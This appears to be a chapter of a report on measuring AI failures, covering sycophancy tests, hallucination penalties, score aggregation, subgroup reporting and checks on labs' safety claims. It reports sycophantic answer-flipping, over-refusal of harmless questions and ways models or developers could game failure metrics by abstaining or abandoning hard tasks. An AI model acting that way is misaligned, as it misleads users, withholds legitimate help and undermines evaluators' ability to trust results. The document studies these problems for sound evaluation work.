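Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short conversations about 760,000 times with eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each conversation contained a question, an answer and a line of pushback, and a matched version left out the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the difference between how often models changed their answers with it and without it. Without this comparison, ordinary inconsistency can look like sycophancy. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers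 without any pushback.

The arithmetic problems had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a model that changed its answer had corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Sonnet often redid the calculation. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, 70% to 91% of its replies showed numerical work, compared with 15% when there was no pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 was about 16 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. A developer who rewarded a low flip rate would discourage Sonnet from correcting its mistakes as well as discouraging Haiku from abandoning right answers.

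A model's ranking also depends on how the pushback is worded. On 240 moral questions, users either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without giving an opinion, and the models' rankings under the two were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. The rankings agreed more when models had to answer yes or no, but partly because pressure made the models more likely to say "no" whatever the question.

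Two nearly equal flip rates can have different causes. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) tested three models in six languages and recorded whether each answer was right before the pushback. Qwen 2.5, a small model from 2024, changed 49.8% of its answers on questions about common misconceptions and 52.1% on questions about academic subjects.

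| Qwen 2.5, share of all trials | Misconceptions | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a right answer | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| Changed a wrong answer | 26.9% | 23.9% |
| All changed answers | 49.8% | 52.1% |

Right answers that the model abandoned were the smaller part of the total on the first set of questions and the larger part on the second. This difference is modest, but it affects the remedy, because a model that abandons right answers needs more resistance to pressure, while one that starts with wrong answers needs more knowledge. The paper's own example of similar totals is weaker, because the two figures, 64.6% and 52.1%, are 12.5 percentage points apart. Pokharel and Agrawal also class every change from a wrong answer as "uninformed deference", even if the new answer is right, so this category mixes some corrections with failures.

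A metric's definition can also leave out the failure that people have in mind. In the Harvey LAB-AA test, AI agents write legal documents from case files. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a language model first lists claims that may be false, then a second check against the files confirms or dismisses each suspected error. The check covers claims that contradict the files, wrongly attribute content to them, or describe the case without any basis in them. It does not cover citations to case law, so an invented precedent would not count as a hallucination.

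### Which cases to count

The sycophancy results also show how much the denominator matters. On the misconception questions, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 abandoned right answers in almost the same share of all trials, 23.4% and 22.9%. But Llama started with fewer right answers, so it abandoned a larger share of them, 48.6% compared with 35.3% for Qwen. The share of all trials measures how often a user would see the failure, while the share of initially right answers measures how likely each model is to abandon a right answer once it has given one.

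A narrow denominator can distort a severity score just as it can a hallucination rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of an agent's rule violations by averaging over only the tasks with a violation, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. If an agent commits a low-severity violation in eight of 100 tasks and a high-severity one in two others, its average severity is 0.4. If the developer eliminates the low-severity violations, the average rises to 1, although the agent now does less harm. To avoid this, they also multiply severity by the share of tasks with a violation. The resulting risk score falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

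### The price of a wrong answer

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess, and a simple calculation gives its size. Let a right answer earn one point, an abstention earn nothing and a wrong answer lose c points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × c

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t equal to c / (1 + c) and solve for c:

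c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a 50% confidence threshold, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 90% confidence, the expected ratio is nine right answers to each wrong one, so a 9-point penalty cancels the points gained.

The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. The table shows Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.1 (68% right, 22% wrong) and Gemini 4 Argon (48% right, 2% wrong), re-scored with four penalties.

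| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 68 | 48 |
| 1 | above 50% | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | above 75% | 2 | 42 |
| 9 | above 90% | −130 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 leads Argon by 20 points with no penalty, ties with it at a penalty of 1, and trails it by 40 points at a penalty of 3. Gemini 4 Carbon beats both at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 it would score below 20 and Argon would lead.

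The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the intended use, compared with the benefit of a right one, so none of these rankings is more correct than the others in general. Suppose a company's staff use a model to look up technical details. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one takes thirty minutes to fix, the penalty should be 3. But abstentions may also waste time. If each one wastes five minutes, a right answer leaves staff 15 minutes better off than an abstention would, and a wrong answer leaves them 25 minutes worse off. The penalty is then 25/15, or about 1.7, and the model should answer whenever it is more than 62.5% confident.

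*AA-Omniscience* builds on an earlier proposal by Wei and colleagues for an adjustable penalty for wrong answers. It sets the penalty at 1, which would be too lenient for drug doses and probably too strict for brainstorming. Wrong answers harm some users of a public ranking more than others, so any single penalty will mislead some of them. A developer testing a product for one purpose can estimate the harm, but should set the penalty before seeing the results. Otherwise someone could pick a penalty that favors the model they prefer, below 1 for Fable 5.1 or above 1 for Argon.

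Re-scoring old answers also can't show how models would respond to the new scoring rule, because they gave those answers under the original instructions. If a tester told Fable 5.1 that it would lose nine points for each error, it might abstain more often and score well above −130. But it might still guess too often, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment did even when the questions included the penalty.

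### Averages, minimums and pass conditions

After scoring each case, the tester has to combine the scores, and averaging is only one way. A minimum keeps only the worst score. A tail average is the mean of a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Risk managers in finance call this expected shortfall. A pass condition sets a requirement that a good result elsewhere can't offset. The three invented systems below each completed 100 tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

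| System | Average | Minimum | Average of the worst ten | All tasks at 50 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 on every task | 90 | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| B: 98 on 95 tasks, 20 on five | 94.1 | 20 | 59 | No |
| C: 96 on 99 tasks, 0 on one | 95.0 | 0 | 86.4 | No |

The average ranks system A last, while the other three methods rank it first. The minimum and the tail average rank B and C differently. C has the single worst result, but B fails five times as often, and only the tail average reflects both. A tester who cares about one catastrophic outcome might still prefer the minimum.

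A minimum depends heavily on chance. Suppose a system is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 cases per group. The worst group will still score only about 82% on average, because chance will usually push at least one group's score well below 90%. Adding more groups lowers the figure again. Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, so it is most informative with a few large groups. A tail average is steadier because it uses more cases, but the tester has to choose how much of the tail to include, from the worst 1%, which gives the minimum in this example, to 100%, which gives the ordinary average.

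Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, which an agent fails if its safety deteriorates at all. If they had included safety in the overall score with the same weight as the other three dimensions, a drop in an agent's safety score from 1.00 to 0.99 would have lowered the overall score by only 0.0025.

But their safety score is itself an average. It is 1 minus the risk described above, so one high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so do four low-severity ones. If the severe violation deletes a customer's database, it should count for far more than four low-severity ones. The rule against any deterioration is also hard to apply with a small test, because chance alone can make the newer of two equally safe versions look worse almost half the time. A workable rule would allow a margin that depends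 on the number of tasks, or require enough tasks to make the margin small.

Harvey LAB-AA applies its pass condition to each task. Three AI judges mark the agent's documents against a list of 44 to 90 criteria, and the headline score for a task is the share of judges who find that every criterion passed. A task gets zero if the documents contain a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* listed these results in early December 2026:

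| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Headline score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% | 11 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed a larger share of criteria than any other model in the top 15, so an average over criteria would have ranked it first. The stricter score ranks it tenth, probably in large part because it averaged more than one material hallucination per task. But that score hardly separates it from GPT-6 Astra, even though Muse Spark hallucinated about 50 times as often. The two models differ by 0.3 points, which is less than half a task in a test of 120. A task can also lose credit for missing a single criterion, so users who worry about hallucinations need to check the hallucination column directly.

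That column may be skewed by its checker, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol checks for the hallucinations. All eight OpenAI entries in the top 15 have fewer than 0.1 material hallucinations per task, and every other entry has at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may really hallucinate that much less, but a checker that misses the kinds of mistakes its own family makes would produce the same pattern. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one. Lawyers could settle the question more directly by checking a sample of documents from each developer's models.

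### How little a failure can weigh in a composite

Including a good failure metric in a composite score can almost hide the failure again. Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 5% in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so even the largest possible change in that rate moves the index by only five points. If Carbon had given a false answer to every question it couldn't answer correctly, its false answers would have risen from about 140 to about 1,260, but its index score would have dropped by only about 4.5 points, leaving it more than four points ahead of Argon. None of the nine tests in the index measures resistance to jailbreaks, so vulnerability to them has no weight.

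The formula can even penalize an improvement. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and leaves about 10 unanswered or only partly answered. Suppose a new version learns the answers to two of those ten and changes nothing else. Its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 (69%) to 22/30 (73%). With weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination, the contribution to the index goes from

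0.10 × 68 + 0.05 × 31.25 = 8.36

to

0.10 × 70 + 0.05 × 26.67 = 8.33.

The loss is tiny, but a model's score should not fall when it answers more questions correctly and makes no additional mistakes. If the index used the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly, the second term would stay the same and the new version would gain 0.2 points.

Giving hallucination a larger weight in the index would make it more visible, but a developer could still offset high hallucination with better results on other tests. The index would need a pass condition to prevent that, such as excluding any model that answers more than a stated share of questions falsely. The publisher would then have to defend the cutoff, and would treat models just above and below it very differently for almost the same behavior.

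### Gaming, abstention and over-refusal

Developers can usually improve a failure metric without fixing the failure. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for their reliability scores in this way could create a false sense of security. The easiest way to improve a hallucination score is to abstain. A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate and would have come fourth on AA-Omniscience at launch. If each wrong answer carried a nine-point penalty, it would beat Fable 5.1 by 130 points.

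A low hallucination rate can be a poor sign of quality in real models, too. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it probably abstained on most questions, but the ranking of hallucination rates doesn't show this.

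Testers can make abstention less rewarding by comparing how many questions models answer correctly at the same error rate. They ask each model to state its confidence with every answer, then discard the least confident answers until false ones remain on, say, 2% of all questions, and count the right answers left. A model that always abstains gets zero. Argon already gets about 48% right at that error rate. Fable 5.1 would have to drop about nine tenths of its false answers to reach it, and how many right answers it lost would depend on how well its stated confidence separates right answers from false ones.

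Agents can avoid errors by abandoning tasks. Harvey LAB-AA leaves abandoned tasks out of its count of hallucinations per task, so an agent could lower that count by abandoning the hardest cases. This wouldn't raise its headline score, because abandoned tasks get zero there.

Safeguards have the same problem, because a model that refuses every request never helps an attacker but is useless to everyone else. The way a test scores refusals can hide or expose over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5 by the company Vals AI. Vals AI first let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

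The score fell by almost 38 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions. Both figures are useful because a customer who has the older model as a backup will get something like the first result, and a customer without one will get the second. But the problem hardly showed in the company's overall index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The best protection against gaming is to pair each failure metric with a measure of what a developer might sacrifice to improve it.

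| Failure metric | An easy way to improve it | What to measure alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered falsely | Abstain more often | Share answered correctly |
| Share of harmful requests answered | Refuse everything on the subject | Refusals of harmless requests on the same subject |
| Share of answers changed under pressure | Never change an answer | Wrong answers corrected after a challenge |
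| Hallucinations per completed task | Abandon difficult tasks | Share of tasks completed |

The paired measure has to cover the cases where the chosen failure would occur. For example, testing a biology safeguard on harmless requests about cooking or travel would not reveal that it also blocks ordinary biology homework. Testers need to include harmless biology questions that resemble the dangerous ones and report the refusal rate for those questions separately from the average.

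## Reporting results by group and by failure type

Even a good metric for one failure can hide a group in which that failure is common, so testers also have to decide how to break the results down. Before seeing any results, a tester should write down which groups and failure types to report, then work out how many cases each group needs. After the test, the tester reports the number of failures and cases in each group, with an interval showing the uncertainty due to chance, next to the previous version's results on the same cases. If possible, the tester also releases the result for every case so others can check groups the report left out.

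### How the practice developed

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page document giving its intended uses and its results by group. They asked for results with confidence intervals, both for single groups, such as women, and for combinations, such as older women. One of their sample cards compared two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity, so readers could see whether a known failure had lessened. The first version performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated the terms more equally.

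*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), known as HELM, tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and measured up to seven properties on each, including accuracy, calibration, fairness and toxicity. Earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of those tasks. The measures other than accuracy revealed failures that accuracy alone would have hidden. One model was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text was altered, for example with typos. Higher accuracy came with worse calibration on one task and better calibration on another. The team also published every prompt and answer.

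Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, called for case-level results to become standard. They describe a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Discovering this requires comparing the answers case by case, which the averages don't allow. They also cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

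Case-level results can also reveal a faulty test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. One test in the archive, meant to measure basic deduction, gives rules such as "cats are afraid of mice" and asks what a particular animal fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name.

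Most published results still include little of this detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, the results came from only one party. No record linked to a plan registered in advance, although some plans may exist outside the public sources the paper used.

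Official guidance is also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

### Choosing groups and sample sizes

A tester who chooses groups after seeing the results can leave out groups where the new version did worse. To guard against such selective reporting, *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends preregistration, which means recording the plan before the study starts. The tester can still report a surprising result in an unplanned group, but should label it as unplanned and check it on new cases.

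The plan should include any feature that experts expect to affect performance. Mitchell and colleagues list equipment, such as the type of camera, and conditions, such as lighting, as well as groups of people. For tests of AI on tissue images, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, advise developers to define the relevant subsets before collecting any images. Developers should then choose the sample size from the precision they need. For a group of n cases with accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about

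1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a system scores 80% on a group of 100 cases, the margin of error is 8 points, so its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The difference between the scores of two such groups has a margin of about 11 points, because chance affects both scores. So if the system scores 80% on one group and 70% on another, it may work equally well for both.

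This formula fails for very small groups. If a system gets 10 out of 10 cases right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although 10 cases are too few to show that the system is perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard error bars are usually much too narrow on small tests, and recommended other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives a range of 72% to 100% for 10 right answers out of 10. Similarly, if a failure never appears in a test of n cases, the 3/n rule allows for a true failure rate of up to about 3/n.

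### Comparing versions on the same cases

A comparison between versions is more precise when both versions answer the same cases. Take the earlier example of a new version that fixes 80 cases out of 1,000 and breaks 30, so that accuracy rises by five points. If an analyst treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the margin on that gain would be 2.9 points. With the fixed and broken cases counted directly, the margin is

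1.96 × √(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² / n) / n

or 2.0 points. Suppose those 1,000 questions are in English and the test also includes 400 in Welsh:

| Language | Cases | Wrong, old version | Wrong, new version | Fixed | Broken | Change in error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 80 | 30 | −5.0 points (−7.0 to −3.0) |
| Welsh | 400 | 80 | 88 | 20 | 28 | +2.0 points (−1.4 to +5.4) |

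The tester can't conclude that the new version is worse in Welsh, because the interval includes zero. But there is good evidence that Welsh speakers benefited less from the update, since the two changes differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 4. A full report would include a table like this for each failure type, because some errors do more harm than others.

### False alarms among many groups

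The more groups a tester compares, the more likely it is that at least one will look different by chance. At the usual 5% level, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. For 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each must meet a 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. With 100 cases per group and accuracy around 80%, the gap needed for statistical significance grows from 11 points to 17. If the true accuracies are 80% and 65%, the test has about a 67% chance of detecting the gap without the correction and only about 27% with it.

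When missing a dangerous failure is worse than investigating a false alarm, a tester can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all the differences flagged. Another option is to flag groups at the ordinary 5% level, then test only those groups again on new cases. If none of the 20 groups had a real problem, the first test would flag one on average, and that group would have a 5% chance of being flagged again.

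### Getting more from small groups

A random sample often contains too few cases from a small group, so testers can deliberately collect more of them. In the first section's example, group B makes up 5% of a system's work, and the new version gets 50% of that group's cases right. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 50 from group B, and the margin of error on the group's accuracy would be 14 points. If testers instead took 400 cases from group B and 600 from group A, that margin would fall to 5 points.

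The raw average of this test would be 77%, which is misleading because group B is heavily over-represented. Weighting each group by its share of actual work gives the correct average, 92.75%. The margin of error on that average grows only from 1.6 points to 1.7, while the estimate for group B becomes far more precise. Finding 400 cases from group B is often the harder part.

When more cases aren't available, the tester can combine information across groups. Separate estimates tend to exaggerate differences between small groups, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes. A method called shrinkage corrects for this by moving each group's score toward the overall score:

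estimate = w × group score + (1 − w) × overall score

w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

Here n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance of a single result (0.16 at 80% accuracy), and τ is the typical true difference between a group and the average. Suppose τ is 5 points and a group scores 60% when the overall score is 80%. With 20 cases in the group, the estimate is 75%, because chance could explain much of the gap. With 500 cases, it is 62%.

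*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's performance for each group partly from results for related groups. Its estimate for older women, for example, can draw on results for other women and for older men, and the method uses the data to set how much it borrows. It can also use summary results from other customers who have tested the same model. In the paper's experiments, data from even one other customer improved the estimates.

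Sometimes the alternative is to publish no results for small groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) applies a related method to the main US school assessment, where withholding these results makes disparities hard to identify. But shrinkage can also hide a failure. If the system's true accuracy is 60% for the group with 20 cases, an estimate of 75% makes the problem look much milder, so the report should give the raw counts as well as the adjusted estimate.

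### Groups that nobody has labeled

All these methods need a list of groups, and the important one may be missing from it, as with the X-rays of patients who had a collapsed lung but no chest drain. Software can look for such groups by grouping similar cases and checking how well the system does on each set. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried this on medical images in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, using a simplified version of an earlier method called DOMINO.

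The method takes the images and the tested model's predictions as inputs. A separate model, CLIP, converts each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and the method compresses that list. It then sorts the images into 15 groups whose members look alike and have similar predictions, with a setting that controls how much weight the predictions get. The researchers formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. Only the accuracy measurement requires correct diagnoses.

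To check the method, the researchers added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to chest X-rays. Each mark appeared more often on images of patients with the disease, so the model could learn to rely on the mark. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger gap caused by the tags. The software had no information about either mark but still found groups that revealed this larger gap.

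On real chest X-rays, the model had to recognize an enlarged heart. The software found groups where the model's accuracy was below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. The standard analysis by 20 recorded attributes, such as age and sex, found no groups with accuracy that low. However, the researchers averaged each image's results over all its attributes for this comparison, which tends to narrow the range and may have exaggerated the software's advantage.

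In the most striking result, the model classified only 5% of one group of skin lesion photographs correctly. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. These photographs made up about 1% of the test images, too few to affect the overall accuracy much.

This discovery may be less surprising than it seems. The software sorts images partly by the model's predictions, so it may have just grouped together lesions that the model called malignant. When malignant lesions are rare, most of the lesions that even a useful model calls malignant are benign. The tester would need to compare this group with other lesions that look similar before concluding that the model has a special weakness.

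The discovered groups can also be hard to use. On the chest X-rays, they did not match any recorded attribute well, so a hospital would not know which patients to protect. Giving more weight to the predictions produced larger gaps but eventually made the groups less coherent. A discovered group is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until someone has looked at the images, described what they have in common, and tested that description on new cases.

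### When a gap does not mean a worse model

A performance gap between groups can mislead even when it is measured accurately. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. Groups may differ in how predictable their outcomes are, so even the best possible model will generally score differently across them, and more data won't remove the difference.

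In one of their simulations, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill, from a single measurement x. The chance of a "yes" depends on x in the same way for everyone:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/2))

Suppose the chance of a "yes" outcome rises with x, from 27% when x is −2 to 50% when x is 0. The average of x is −2 in one group and 0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The most accurate rule predicts "no" when x is below 0 and "yes" when it is above. This rule is right about 72% of the time in the group centered on −2, but only 60% in the group centered on 0, where the chance of a "yes" is often close to 50%. To close the gap, a developer would have to find better information about the harder group or make worse predictions for the easier one.

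Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary results by group. The tester chooses a variable that might explain the gap, such as x, then reweights the whole population so that its mix of x matches the group's:

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

In this simulation T is zero for both groups, so the difference in x explains the entire gap. If T is clearly different from zero, x alone doesn't explain the gap. For example, the same measurement might carry a different risk in each group.

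They also tried the method on California census data, where the correct variable to control for is unknown. Recorded characteristics such as age and education explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income than in predictions of who had public health insurance.

A model can be bad even when T is zero. Suppose a badly trained model makes unnecessary mistakes whenever x is near 0. People with x near 0 are affected at the same rate in both groups, so T is still zero, although most of the people affected are in the group centered on 0. The choice of control variable also matters. Controlling for chest drains might make a gap between two hospitals disappear, but the model would still miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains.

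Selection bias, which arises when some people are less likely than others to be in the data, can mislead further. In another simulation, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in both groups. Of those with the outcome, they include 50% in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the recorded risk is therefore

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.80) ≈ 38%

in one group and

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 24%

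in the other. A model that knows each person's group and fits the data perfectly will repeat these figures. If the test data have the same bias, the model will look well calibrated for both groups, while it underestimates everyone's risk and does so most for the group with more missing cases. This could happen if many sick people in that group never saw a doctor. Reweighting can't reveal the problem unless the tester knows how people came to be in the data.

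These arguments mostly concern comparisons between groups. To check whether a failure persists, a tester compares two versions within the same group, and if both answer the same cases, a difference in difficulty can't explain any change between them. The simulation is still a useful warning, because an error rate of 40% would persist in every later version that had only x to work with. Selection bias can also distort comparisons between versions, since the same people are missing from both tests.

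### The costs of more detailed reports

Many datasets don't record the groups a tester wants to compare, and collecting that information can be intrusive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using the labels people choose for themselves, or stating when a label is someone else's perception. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) warns that inferring people's race or gender can put members of marginalized groups at risk. Wrong labels also make gaps look smaller. If a system is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another of the same size, and a random fifth of each is labeled as the other, the measured accuracies will be 88% and 82%.

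If testers release their questions, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. Homeyer and colleagues say that test data should ideally stay unpublished, with an independent body running the evaluation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can also help, since developers can remove known questions from their training data and outsiders can investigate suspected leaks. It suggests withholding some questions, giving access only to verified researchers, or releasing the data after a delay. A tester could also publish each case's group and results but not the question. Others could then check the intervals and count regressions, though they couldn't judge whether the questions were fair.

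Detailed reports can also become too long to be useful. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, and reporting three failure types for each combination gives 3,072 rates. If each rate is tested for a change between versions at the 5% significance level, about 150 will appear to have changed even if none has. Policy specialists told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they had little time to piece together technical results, so the researchers' system opens with a plain-language summary and offers the details separately.

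A developer can do the same by putting the most serious failures on the first page, with old and new rates for the groups most at risk, and putting the remaining results in a searchable file. The developer should choose which failures go on the first page before the test. Otherwise, a failure that became more common could end up in the file, where few readers would find it.

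## Judging a laboratory's claim that a model is safer

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, an executive told reporters that the company was "improving on pretty much every dimension of safety," according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Nobody can check that claim as it stands, because it includes no test or older model for comparison.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, is more specific, and its results are more mixed. It covers two models, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-5.2 Instant. Across eleven categories of difficult requests, Thinking did better than its predecessor in ten and tied in the other. Instant did worse than its predecessor in five, including hate, where the rate of unsafe responses rose from 10.3% to 19.8%. The executive's statement fits Thinking fairly well on these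 tests, but not Instant.

### The parts of a checkable claim

A reader can check a claim of improved safety if the developer states five things. The last column applies them to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 makes fewer factual errors.

| Part | What to state | The GPT-5.2 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The exact behavior that counts | A factual error in a response |
| Denominator | The cases checked for it | All claims, or all responses, on prompts like those in ChatGPT |
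| Older model | The name and version | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| Tools and settings | Web search, reasoning effort, added safeguards | Search on, maximum reasoning effort |
| Tester | Who ran the test and who graded it | OpenAI, with AI models as graders |

A change in any one of these can shrink an improvement or reverse it, and the GPT-5.2 claim is a good example.

### Checking the GPT-5.2 claim

OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. It tested both on anonymized ChatGPT queries and used AI models to look for errors, but warns that these models can make mistakes too. The system card describes a similar test but is more cautious, calling the new model "on par with" its predecessors or "slightly better."

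The card gives its percentages in charts. The first two rows below are the figures Lyubimova reports from it. The third comes from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which repeats the news site Mashable's reading of OpenAI's documents.

| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
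| Average hallucination rate without search | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* gives GPT-5.2's rate with web access as 5.8%, so the first two rows almost certainly come from tests with search on, and the third row probably also counts responses with a major error.

The size of the improvement seems to depend heavily on search. Responses with a major error became 34% less common with search on, close to the 30% in OpenAI's announcement, but only 14% less common without it.

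The size of an improvement also depends on which older model is used for comparison. With search on, GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, so half of GPT-5.2's three-point gain over GPT-5.1 only made up for that decline. Major errors were 21% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5. Without search, each model improved on the one before.

The error rate is higher for responses than for claims because a typical response contains many claims. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error but only 0.8% of claims are wrong, the average response must contain at least seven claims. A user who relies on whole answers should look at the response rate in the second row, even if a company advertises the lower claim rate in the first.

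The card's text doesn't give the number of prompts OpenAI used. With 500 prompts per model, a drop from 8.8% to 5.8% could be chance, but with 5,000 it almost certainly would not be. If the automated grader misses half of all major errors, the true rates are about twice as high as reported, but the relative improvement is the same as long as the grader misses the same share for both models.

### Fewer errors in ChatGPT, more on AA-Omniscience

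From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of AA-Omniscience questions answered falsely rose from about 32% to 45%. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review written at the launch, gives net scores of +2 for GPT-5.1 and −4 for GPT-5.2, a six-point drop. The later records described above show almost the same drop, so it was probably not a fluke of one run.

A model can give more correct answers and also more false ones, because the share of questions it answers falsely is the share it doesn't answer correctly multiplied by its hallucination rate. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 on AA-Omniscience, the share not answered correctly fell from 62.3% to 55.7%, but the hallucination rate rose from 51.9% to 81.2%, so the share answered falsely rose from about 32% to about 45%.

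Suppose that people ask easier questions and the models can search the web, so that GPT-5.1 fails to find the right answer 10% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 5%. If they guess as readily as before, GPT-5.1 answers 5.2% of questions falsely and GPT-5.2 answers 4.1% falsely. GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors even though it is still more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. At these hallucination rates, it makes fewer errors whenever the share of questions it can't answer is less than 64% of GPT-5.1's share. On AA-Omniscience, its share was 89% of GPT-5.1's.

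This explanation fits the published figures, but nobody has tested it directly. Search can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's error rate also fell without it. Everyday questions are probably easier than those on AA-Omniscience, whose makers removed the easy ones, and the two tests may have used different reasoning settings.

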